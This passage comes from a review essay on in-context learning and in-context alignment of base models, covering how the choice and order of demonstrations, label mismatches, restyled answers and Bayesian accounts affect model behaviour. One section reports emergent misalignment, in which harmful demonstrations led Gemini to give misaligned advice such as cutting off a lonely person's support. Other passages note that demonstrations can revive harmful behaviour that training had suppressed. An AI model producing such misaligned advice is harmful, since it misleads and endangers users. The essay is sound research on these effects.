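| Gemma-2 9B | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
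| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

Llama 3 breaks the pattern, mostly because of DBPedia. Gemma-3 27B, the largest of the open models, was less steady overall than Qwen2.5 7B, largely because of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Its order sensitivity on MMLU was 5.3 points and its selection sensitivity 9.3, while on four of the other six datasets both were below or close to 1 point. Larger models seem to be less sensitive typically but still very sensitive occasionally.

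GPT-5-nano, one of the newest models in the grid, was less steady than average when the order changed. Li and colleagues describe it as the most sensitive to ordering, which is true of the ratio, but three of the open models had larger order sensitivities. They did not test the full-size GPT-5 because it was beyond their budget.

Qin and colleagues tested far more models, fifty in all, though they varied the formatting of prompts and not the demonstrations. They changed details such as capital letters and separators, and looked at what happened inside the model's calculation as well as at its answers. Their unit is the interaction, meaning the joint effect of a group of words on how strongly the model favours the right answer. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word does alone. For each important interaction, they compared its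 effect I under one format with its effect I′ under another:

|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

A model's sensitivity score is the average of this quantity. It is 0 if the formats make no difference and cannot exceed 2. The fifty models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so formatting changed the calculation substantially in all of them. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

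Larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same series, and fine-tuned models almost always scored lower than their base models. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, scored higher than models that use all of them. Adding demonstrations to the prompt also lowered the scores, and for most models the first demonstration caused the biggest drop. The same pattern held when Qin and colleagues reworded the prompts or rearranged the instructions.

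In-context alignment uses base models, which are less steady than trained assistants, so tests on trained assistants will tend to understate how sensitive the method is to its prompt. But the method also puts demonstrations in the prompt, and a single one may remove much of the sensitivity to formatting. Qin and colleagues didn't test whether it also reduces sensitivity to the other demonstrations.

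### Do more demonstrations help?

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that the order of demonstrations can matter more in reasoning tasks as their number grows. In classification, they reproduced the earlier finding that order matters less with more demonstrations. They used up to 128 demonstrations, each with a worked solution, and measured the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders. On problems in geometry, number theory and detective stories, this variation grew as they added demonstrations, both for Qwen2.5 14B, which answers directly, and for Qwen3 14B, which writes out its reasoning first. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the trend was the same when the researchers drew a fresh sample of demonstrations.

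They think a model learns a procedure from worked solutions as it reads them, so earlier examples affect what it can learn from later ones. As evidence, they ordered demonstrations so that the subject changed gradually from one to the next, and gained up to 5.42 points on one mathematics task with 64 demonstrations.

The best way to choose demonstrations also differed between the two kinds of task. For sorting bank customers' questions, demonstrations similar to the new question worked better than dissimilar ones. For reasoning, the most similar demonstrations did worse than either the least similar ones or an unselected set, apparently because problems that look alike can need different methods.

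Even in classification, adding demonstrations may be slow to reduce the effect of their order. Batorski and Swoboda's search for a good order gained 2.4 points with four demonstrations and 2.7 with 32. The demonstrations in an assistant's prompt are long, worked-out answers, more like Chung and colleagues' solutions than like labelled sentences. A developer who adds more of them in the hope of making their order irrelevant could make the order matter more.

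### When demonstrations make little difference

If a model gains nothing from demonstrations, their order should not matter much. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that recent models often gain little or nothing from them on mathematics. They instructed trained assistants to reason step by step, with or without worked examples, and the stronger models usually did as well or better without the examples.

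Earlier tests had suggested otherwise, partly because of a marking error. Common marking software took the last number in an output as the answer. Models without demonstrations tended to put the answer in a box, as instructed, but sometimes wrote other numbers after it, so the software marked right answers wrong. Demonstrations had raised scores largely by teaching a format the software could read. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the marking, most of the advantage disappeared. When they replaced half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX", the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B hardly changed.

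Some older and weaker models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, still benefited. This fits the history, since the models of 2021 needed demonstrations to do a task at all. A bad order could therefore ruin their performance, whereas a strong model in 2025 could often do the task from the instruction alone. The marking error also casts some doubt on other measurements of sensitivity in mathematics, because changing the demonstrations can change the format of an answer without changing the reasoning.

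Demonstrations still matter to the newest models on some tasks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task that no instruction fully explains. They placed names of fruit on a hidden grid, showed the model a random walk between neighbouring fruit, and asked which fruit lay two steps away in a certain direction. Each demonstration used a different arrangement of fruit. Demonstrations substantially improved the results of the closed models Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Terra, and GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 demonstrations. The researchers had turned the models' written reasoning off or set it to low, which probably made the models more dependent on the prompt. With open Qwen3 models, random answers in the demonstrations lowered accuracy a good deal, so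 the content of the demonstrations clearly mattered on this task.

New base models can also be quite sensitive to the choice of demonstrations. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), by Yandex's Alice AI Team, reports that scores on reasoning tests were "particularly sensitive to demonstrations", both for the team's own model and for other companies' open base models. Longer worked solutions in the prompt generally led to higher scores. On the hardest problems, the team dropped demonstrations because these could limit how long the model reasoned.

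The team also found that a demonstration could change which question the model answered. They had trained a version of the model on many machine-written questions and answers, in which answers about a person's age regularly included dates. Without demonstrations, this version gave the poet Lermontov's age at death as 26. After one demonstration saying that Pushkin was born in 1799, it answered the same question with 1814, Lermontov's birth year. It also gave birth years for other dead writers, but still gave ages for living ones. Demonstrations without dates did not have this effect.

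When the team trained on reworded and more varied versions of the same questions and answers, the problem disappeared in the few examples they tried. This is only a promising sign, but it suggests that steadiness depends on a model's training data as well as its size and age. A newer model is likely to be steadier on a familiar task with a clear instruction. There is much less reason to expect this on an unfamiliar task, or where the demonstration is the main clue to what the user wants.

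### Replacing an assistant's examples

In research on in-context alignment, Lin and colleagues tested the choice of demonstrations more directly by replacing all three of URIAL's. The average rating of Mistral-7B's answers went from 4.63 to 4.64 out of 5. They had written the replacements in the same careful style, so the result is evidence that the subjects of the demonstrations hardly affect the average rating, but it doesn't show how well carelessly written demonstrations would work.

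Zhao and colleagues also drew random sets of three examples from SkillMix, the high-quality collection that supplied their longer prompts. For the first answers in MT-Bench, these sets did as well as URIAL's three examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and better on Llama-3.1-8B, though nobody had chosen them for their tone or to include a refusal. Random sets of three from Evol-Instruct, a lower-quality collection, did worse than URIAL's on both models. So other examples can work as well as URIAL's, but the quality of the collection they come from matters.

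The researchers also tested every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the written rules that come before them. With more demonstrations, the model's first answers improved but its follow-up answers got worse. The rules made hardly any difference to either, though MT-Bench barely tests the rules about harmful requests.

Searching for examples worked better than drawing them at random. Zhao and colleagues used a greedy search to add a fourth, fifth and sixth example in turn, keeping the best candidate at each step. Most of the 100 candidates improved Llama-3.1-8B's score when added fourth, so the model benefited from most good examples, and it benefited more from a few of them. The search and the final test used different models as judges, which reduces the risk that the chosen examples scored well only because of one judge's quirks.

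The best demonstrations were still partly specific to the test used to select them, just as some orders worked for GSM8K and not for MATH. Zhao and colleagues tried the same prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference model's. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best fourth demonstration raised this win rate from 7.28% to 8.61%. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, it raised the MT-Bench score from 7.00 to 7.52 but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 8.22% to 7.53%.

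For ordinary requests, a developer with good material to choose from doesn't need to worry much about which three examples to use. Order should also be a minor concern, since three examples have only six possible orders and the developer can try them all.

### What a steady average can hide

Even a difference as small as the one between 4.63 and 4.64 can matter, because Lin and colleagues' average combines six ratings, only one of which measures safety. That rating comes from 200 harmful requests. If a new set of demonstrations led the model to answer three of them in full, so that their ratings dropped from 5 to 1, the safety rating would fall by 12/200, or 0.06, and the average would fall by 0.01. That is the same size as the change from the swap, and a slight improvement in friendliness could offset it.

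The safety rating by itself is more informative, but it is also an average. Llama-2-70B's safety score was only 0.08 lower with one of URIAL's demonstrations than with all three. That gap could mean that many answers were slightly worse, or that four more requests out of 200 got a fully harmful answer, which would matter a great deal in a product with millions of users.

Accuracy has the same weakness. If a model gets 70% of questions right with each of two orders, it may get the same questions right both times, or it may get as many as 60% of the questions right with only one of the orders. Li and colleagues' formulas would show no sensitivity in either case, because they use only the total for each combination. An average also misses changes in how the model responds to requests that the test doesn't include, such as a harmful request in another language or at the end of a long conversation.

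Most research on the choice and order of demonstrations measures accuracy on questions with known answers. Li, Chung, Cheng, and Batorski and Swoboda all measure it on tasks in classification, mathematics and general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues measured the quality of an assistant's answers and suggest safety-oriented tasks for future work. Lin and colleagues rated safety, but as an average over all the harmful requests. None of these studies tests whether rearranging a set of demonstrations changes which requests a model refuses or what values it expresses. The two-point figure measures accuracy, and refusals could be more or less stable.

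There is some reason to expect a model's refusals to be stable in clear cases and unstable in borderline ones. Batorski and Swoboda's search for a better order barely helped with film reviews, where the model was nearly always right, but helped a lot with subjective sentences, where it was often wrong. A plain request for help with torture is probably like the film reviews, so almost any decent set of demonstrations will lead to a refusal. A novelist's question about poisons may be more like the subjective sentences, so the answer could depend on which demonstration comes last.

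## What does a model copy from an example?

Swapping all three of URIAL's demonstrations for others hardly changed the average rating, so a base model doesn't seem to need those particular questions and answers. It must take something more general from them. That could include the pairing of each request with an answer that responds to it, the answer's content, and its style and format. It could also include the surrounding text, which frames a demonstration either as behaviour for the model to continue or as material to read. Researchers have altered each of these, but seldom without changing another. The pairing matters far more for an assistant's answers than early work on classification suggested.

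### Wrong labels do little harm in classification

In a classification task, the answer in each demonstration is a label, such as "positive" for a favourable film review. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models sixteen demonstrations each, then replaced the labels with random ones from the task's list of possible labels. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

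Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When the researchers removed the inputs or the labels, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned to recognise positive reviews in pre-training, and that the demonstrations helped by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to lay out the answer.

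A random label in a two-way task is right half the time, so the models still saw many correct pairs. When every label was wrong, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) repeated the random-label result on small base models, then had the models classify descriptions of dogs after eight demonstrations all labelled "cat". Accuracy was 12% or less in all six models, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations used both labels equally. When the labels were a mix of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". In one model, Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the right answer off the middle layers, but the later layers overrode it. Liu's tasks have very short answers, so this is only a hint about assistants, but a model is probably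 most likely to copy whatever all its demonstrations share. All three of URIAL's answers begin with "Hi!" or "Hello!".

Correct demonstrations can still mislead a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 32 film-review demonstrations, reversed the meaning of some by adding a negation ("I can't say…"), and changed the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, sometimes below accuracy with no demonstrations, even though each sentence came with an explicit instruction to judge sentiment. Qiu and colleagues think that so many negations make reversal look like part of the task.

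### Mismatched answers do a lot of harm in an assistant

Min and colleagues left open-ended answers to later work, partly because it is hard to produce an answer that is wrong for its question but still the right sort of text. Zhao and colleagues tested mismatched answers on URIAL's three demonstrations, and on a set of six that added the three from their greedy search. In one version they moved every answer along by one place, so the prompt kept all the original answers but each followed the wrong request. In others they gave each request a random answer, either from the same category (a coding question with the answer to another coding question) or from a different one. The table shows scores for first answers on MT-Bench.

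| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Requests only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers shifted by one place | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers, other category | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
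| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

Shifting the answers by one place lowered scores by 1.3 to 5.7 points, and every score with shifted answers was lower than the score with no demonstrations. In classification, by contrast, the losses were small.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that answers need correct content and, especially, correct style. Random answers from another category did worse than random answers from the same category in all four columns. But a coding answer paired with the wrong coding question is closer in both relevance and style, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. The shifted answers are more informative because they have the same content and style as the correct set, so the loss must come from the pairing.

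Surprisingly, the pairing seems to add little when it is correct. With three demonstrations, the answers alone scored within about 0.1 of the full pairs. A base model probably already predicts answers that fit their questions, since most answers in ordinary text do, so correct pairs only confirm this pattern. Mismatched pairs are evidence of an unusual document in which answers don't fit, so the best continuation is another mismatched answer. A wrong label is much weaker evidence of such a document, because "positive" is still a possible reply to a question about a review. The requests alone also did harm, as expected of base models, which tend to follow a question with more questions.

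With six demonstrations, the correct pairing raised the score by more, 0.4 points on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error here, and the Mistral model with no demonstrations scored 6.61 in another of their measurements. The worst kind of mismatch with six demonstrations also differs between the two models.

None of these prompts contained answers that were relevant but false. Min and colleagues describe the nearest evidence, a mathematics study in which Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that attaching a worked solution to the wrong problem hurt performance a good deal, while mistakes such as wrong equations did less harm than expected. An example's relevance may therefore matter more than its accuracy. Someone writing a seed set could miss a false statement in an otherwise good demonstration, because it might not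 lower the scores enough to be noticed.

### Plain and restyled answers

Much of the character of URIAL's answers comes from rewriting. Lin and colleagues compared them with plain demonstrations, in which the answer to a question about renewable energy might begin "Solar energy, wind energy". Llama-2-7B received an average rating of 3.18 out of 5 with the plain demonstrations and 4.33 with URIAL. Every rating improved, but safety rose the most, from 1.97 to 4.29, accounting for about a third of the difference between the averages.

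The prompts differed in more than wording. URIAL also has a system prompt, which calls for detailed, engaging answers and allows refusals. The model's answers were also longer with URIAL, at 200 words compared with 87, which could easily raise a judge's rating for depth.

Length can't be the whole explanation, because the same model averaged 162 words with no demonstrations and scored only 2.90. The plain demonstrations nearly halved the length of its answers, so the model evidently copied their brevity, although nobody intended it to.

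Lin and colleagues also chose demonstrations for each question by searching 800,000 examples for the most similar requests. This method averaged 3.72, better than plain demonstrations but well below URIAL. The result suggests that good style matters more than a related subject, although the system prompt again gives URIAL an advantage.

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the system prompt's contribution more directly. They divided URIAL's prompt into the format (symbols that mark off requests and answers), the system prompt and the examples, and tested every combination on Llama-2 base models. GPT-4o rated the answers to 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests.

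| Parts of the prompt | 7B average | 7B safety | 70B average | 70B safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.16 |
| Format | 2.60 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 1.74 |
| System prompt | 3.10 | 2.92 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.81 | 4.43 |
| Examples | 4.28 | 4.17 | 4.73 | 4.99 |
| Format and examples | 4.30 | 4.75 | 4.79 | 4.97 |
| System prompt and examples | 4.34 | 5.00 | 4.77 | 5.00 |
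| All three | 4.19 | 4.97 | 4.83 | 5.00 |

The examples matter by far the most. The 7B model's worst average with examples, 4.19, is higher than the 70B model's best without them, 3.81. With examples, the system prompt hardly changes the average, though it makes the 7B model safer and slightly less helpful. It has more effect without examples, so it might also have helped Lin and colleagues' plain demonstrations a good deal. The 70B model's result with only a system prompt is strange because, in 161 of 200 cases, the model repeated the word "Query:" from the prompt's layout instead of answering.

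Huang and colleagues then tested wording more cleanly by keeping the three requests and replacing URIAL's answers with GPT-4's. They used a later version of the prompt, with a question about deep-frying a turkey in place of the detective request. On the 13B model, GPT-4's answers led to slightly better ratings for helpfulness, clarity, depth and engagement, but the safety rating fell from 4.95 to 3.84. On the 7B model, it fell from 4.97 to 3.50.

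The researchers traced some of this to one missing sentence. In reply to the question about torturing a friend, GPT-4 had expressed sympathy, warned against revenge and suggested talking to the friend calmly. Any person would take this as a refusal, but GPT-4 never said it wouldn't help. When Huang and colleagues inserted URIAL's sentence, "However, I cannot assist with that request," safety rose to 3.88 on the 7B model and 4.36 on the 13B model. Answers with the lowest possible safety rating fell from 32 to 23 in 100 on the 7B model and from 21 to 11 on the 13B model.

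The 70B model hardly needed the sentence, since it had scored 4.92 without it. The smaller models seem to have copied the form of GPT-4's reply, a sympathetic opening and plenty of advice, without the judgement behind it. Restoring the sentence recovered only about a quarter of the lost safety on the 7B model and half on the 13B model, so other features of URIAL's answers must matter too. Brevity may be one, since models prompted with GPT-4's answers wrote two to three times as much in reply to harmful requests.

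### Behaviour to continue, or text to read

All the prompts so far encourage the model to imitate the examples. URIAL's prompt presents the example answers as the base model's own and ends where the next answer should begin. This encouragement can matter as much as the content of the examples, as research on emergent misalignment shows. This is when a model picks up one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning. In 2025 Afonin and colleagues found that harmful examples in a prompt could also cause it, and that instructions to prioritise the context made it worse.

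*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu from the one who tested labels) describes that finding and points out that such prompts both expose the model to harmful text and ask it to write the next answer in the series. To separate these effects, the researchers took eight harmful answers, giving either reckless financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They presented the answers in one version of the prompt as the assistant's replies to users, and in the other as excerpts from documents to consult, without the users' questions. They repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject, putting 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro each time.

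When the model saw the financial advice as demonstrations, 30.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when it saw the same advice as documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap appeared in all twenty comparisons, and it was nearly as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For example, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model with harmful demonstrations recommended cutting off the person's social support. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers. People who checked 320 of them without knowing which prompt had produced them agreed with its judgments 97% of the time.

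The documents lacked the question-and-answer layout, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the layout was responsible. They restored it and found no misaligned answers when they labelled the financial examples as bad, and 0.8% when they labelled them as other people's cases. A plain log of the assistant's earlier replies gave 3.9%, which rose to 52.3% with an instruction to continue in the same manner. The same instruction raised the figure for documents from 0% to 68.0%, but it produced no misaligned answers with harmless advice of the same length. The effect therefore needs both harmful content and an invitation to continue it.

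The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of about 11 points for financial advice, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples. When the harmful text came from a software tool and the prompt asked the model to continue in the same manner, Gemini did, much as it did when the text appeared as its own earlier replies, but Grok mostly didn't. In Gemini, the effect of financial examples was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model refused more often.

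Liu and colleagues accept that these results may show only that a model good at following instructions will behave badly when the prompt asks it to continue bad behaviour. They also tested only trained assistants, most of them closed models that a company can alter without changing the name. A base model has had no training in refusing, so it might well be more susceptible to harmful demonstrations, but this experiment can't confirm it.

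The form of a training example also affects how far its content spreads, even though no surrounding prompt presents the example as mere evidence. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful or peculiar training material, turning advice into computer code or code into advice without changing the content, and then fine-tuned models on it. The rewriting reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

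### One answer and its possible lessons

URIAL's detective demonstration shows how many features a single answer can have. The request begins "You are a detective interrogating a suspect" and mentions the suspect's rights. The answer greets the user, stresses the law, and lists six numbered techniques, such as building rapport and presenting evidence. It then warns that intimidation and coercion are illegal, and ends by asking whether the user wants to know anything else. The table lists what the writers probably intended by each feature and what a model could take from it instead.

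| Feature | Intended lesson | Possible unintended lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Hello!" | Be friendly | Greet the user in every reply, even halfway through a conversation |
| Advises the detective instead of speaking as one | Give practical help | Step out of character whenever a user sets up a role |
| Six numbered points, each with a title | Organise a long answer | Use a list when one sentence would do |
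| Helps with a sensitive task within the law | Don't refuse merely because a subject is sensitive | Help with anything if the request mentions rights or ethics |
| Recommends silence to put pressure on the suspect, and doesn't mention a lawyer | Be specific | Suggest psychological pressure and leave out the other person's protections |
| Ends with a warning that starts "Remember" | State important limits | Add warnings to harmless answers |
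| Closes with an offer of more help | Invite further questions | End every answer with the same question |

Both columns describe the same words, so the text doesn't show which one is right. The other demonstrations can narrow the possibilities. The answer about torture contains a refusal, which makes a model less likely to help with every request. But it also has a greeting and a warning that starts with "Remember", which makes those habits more likely to spread. The advice about silence appears only once, so it may affect little beyond questions about interrogation or persuasion. Lin and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, and their six ratings would probably miss most of the unintended lessons.

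## Why can a few examples have so large an effect?

A language model learns to predict text by many kinds of writers doing many kinds of tasks. The best next word depends on which writer and task produced the text so far, and a demonstration is evidence about both. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) set out this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

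### Examples as evidence

Xie and colleagues use a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On its own, the last line could just as well continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", but the examples make it much more likely that the text is a list of nationalities.

The researchers call whatever the examples have in common a concept. If c is a possible concept, then

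p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions that each concept leads to, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. Demonstrations change these weights without needing to teach the model anything about Marie Curie.

A prompt like this is an odd document, since biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model still infers the right concept if each example supplies more evidence than the abrupt joins between examples take away. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for each join. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes for producing sequences, and that the language model has learned this mixture perfectly.

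The researchers also trained small models on artificial text from five such processes. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. In-context learning failed when all the training text came from one process, and when the prompts came from processes absent from the training text. In this artificial setting, demonstrations could only select from what the models had learned in training, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis claims for real models.

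### The arithmetic of a small prompt

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Let c be one kind of writer, say a careful assistant, and let c′ stand for all the alternatives. If the examples x₁ to x_n are independent once the writer is given, then

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x₁ | c) / p(x₁ | c′)] × … × [p(x_n | c) / p(x_n | c′)]

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before any examples. Each of the other fractions is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an example is from a careful assistant than from the alternatives.

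Suppose the prior probability is 1% and each example has a likelihood ratio of 10. The prior odds are 1 to 99. Three examples multiply the odds by 1,000, giving 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%. If the prior probability is one in a million, the same three examples raise it to only about 0.1%.

| Number of examples | Prior of 1% | Prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
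| 1 | 9.2% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 99.999% | 90.9% |

Both columns change in the same way, but the right one lags by four examples. A base model is probably more like the left column. Courteous, helpful answers are common enough in its training text that a few demonstrations make them the most likely continuation. An assistant model's further training has made one character overwhelmingly probable, so a few demonstrations of a different character hardly change its behaviour.

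A likelihood ratio of 10 is plausible for one example because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its words, each given the words before it. If every word in an 80-word answer is 5% more probable from a careful assistant, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.05⁸⁰, or about 50. Three demonstrations as long as URIAL's contain hundreds of these small pieces of evidence.

The ratio also depends on the alternatives. A careful writer and a reckless one might explain renewable energy in much the same way, so a demonstration on that topic does little to distinguish them. Yet Llama-2-70B was almost as safe with URIAL's renewable-energy demonstration alone as with all three demonstrations. On the Bayesian account, its refusals came from either the system prompt or the prior. People who write such orderly, considerate answers may also be unwilling to help with torture, and a model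 could learn this link from its training text. A demonstration can therefore affect conduct it doesn't show, but only as far as the training text connects the two. Where the connection is weak, a seed set needs an example of the conduct itself.

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning, where the evidence doesn't have to be a demonstration. They describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no demonstrations of this.

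### Why behaviour can change suddenly

The table assumes that every example adds the same amount of evidence. Real models seem to get less from each further example, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this into a formula for the log odds of a behaviour:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here N is the number of demonstrations of the behaviour and b is the log of the prior odds. The constant γ sets how much evidence the demonstrations supply, and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. The last term, which describes activation steering, is zero in an ordinary prompt. The probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). Plotted against N^(1−α), it follows an S-curve that barely rises at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. The researchers added the diminishing returns because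 earlier measurements had shown that pattern, not because they follow from Bayes' rule.

Some invented numbers show how the formula works. With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability is 2% without demonstrations, 12% with four, 50% with 16, 88% with 36 and 98% with 64. Without steering, the crossover point, where the behaviour becomes more likely than not, is

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

If b is −8 instead of −4, N* rises from 16 to 64. Doubling the log odds against a behaviour quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, whereas with constant returns it would only double it.

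To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used sets of yes-or-no questions about five personalities, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a trained assistant, up to 128 questions with answers that fitted one personality, then measured the probability that its answer to a new question would also fit. "Yes" was the fitting answer to only half the questions, so the model couldn't match a personality by repeating one word.

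They combined this with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state, the numbers it computes at one of its layers while processing text. To make the vector, they averaged the internal state over answers that fitted the personality and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. Adding m times this vector should change the log odds by a·m whatever the prompt contains, which is equivalent to changing the prior. Positive steering should move the S-curve left, so fewer demonstrations are needed, and negative steering should move it right.

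The curves moved as expected. The researchers fitted the four constants for each personality and predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the crossover points. The formula worked about as well on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B, except that the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was 0.91. Llama 3.1 70B took on the personalities after only a few examples, so a larger model isn't necessarily harder to influence with examples.

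The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards random chance. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Predicting behaviour at a new steering strength is easier than predicting it for a new personality, which would need new constants.

The formula describes averages over many random sets of examples, and N is the only term in it that describes the demonstrations. Its main limitation for someone choosing a seed set is therefore that it can't predict whether one set of three will work better than another. But the S-curve suggests where such differences would matter. Suppose that better wording adds 0.4 to the log odds of a refusal. This would raise a 50% probability of refusing to 60%, but a 98.2% probability only to 98.8%. This supports the earlier guess that refusals are stable in clear cases and unstable in borderline ones.

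### Does fine-tuning change the prior or the knowledge?

A trained assistant might rarely behave badly because bad behaviour has a low prior, or because training has removed the knowledge of how to do it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that separates the two. With two possible tasks, the probability that a model gives to the next example after n examples is

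[ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)]

Each ρ is the prior probability of a task, and each P is the probability of an example under that task. K measures how much evidence the model gets from each example. If training only lowers a task's ρ, the model can still do the task when a prompt supplies enough evidence for it. Training that lowers P weakens the model's knowledge of the task.

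Arora and colleagues trained small models on the same kind of artificial text as Xie and colleagues, again generated by five processes. They then fine-tuned the models on text from just one process. A small amount of fine-tuning greatly changed the prior but not the models' knowledge of the other processes. More fine-tuning damaged that knowledge as well. Larger models needed more training to suppress the other processes. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse outputs. It reduced the models' knowledge of all five processes, including the one it was meant to favour.

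They then compared the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the trained version had lower priors for harmful behaviour, but its estimated probability of that behaviour still approached certainty as the examples accumulated. Demonstrations can therefore bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. If training mostly moves the prior, a little more training could move it the other way, which may help explain why even one training example can restore lost refusals.

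These conclusions depend on the formula being right, and the evidence for that is mixed. When Arora and colleagues fitted it to the first 5% of each curve from the artificial text, it predicted the rest better than three formulas with no basis in Bayes' rule. When they fitted whole curves, the other formulas did about as well, both on artificial text and real models. They say their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but don't prove it.

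### The problem of order

If demonstrations are independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by some factor, and the order of multiplication can't change the result. The order effects measured in real models therefore count against this account. Xie and colleagues also found order effects in their artificial setting, where rearranging four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a related requirement called the martingale property, which any Bayesian method must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. Suppose a model has the results for 50 patients in its prompt and gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery. The model then generates results for more patients, and these are added to the prompt. Over many repetitions, its average prediction should stay at 60%, because the generated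 results contain no new information.

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 on simulated coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve and simple patient records. With coin tosses, most models passed when they generated half as many results as the prompt contained, but their predictions drifted more often when they generated twice as many. With the bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on the shorter run. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

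Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian but measure how much the failures cost. They compare a model's predictions with ideal Bayesian ones and split the average error into two parts:

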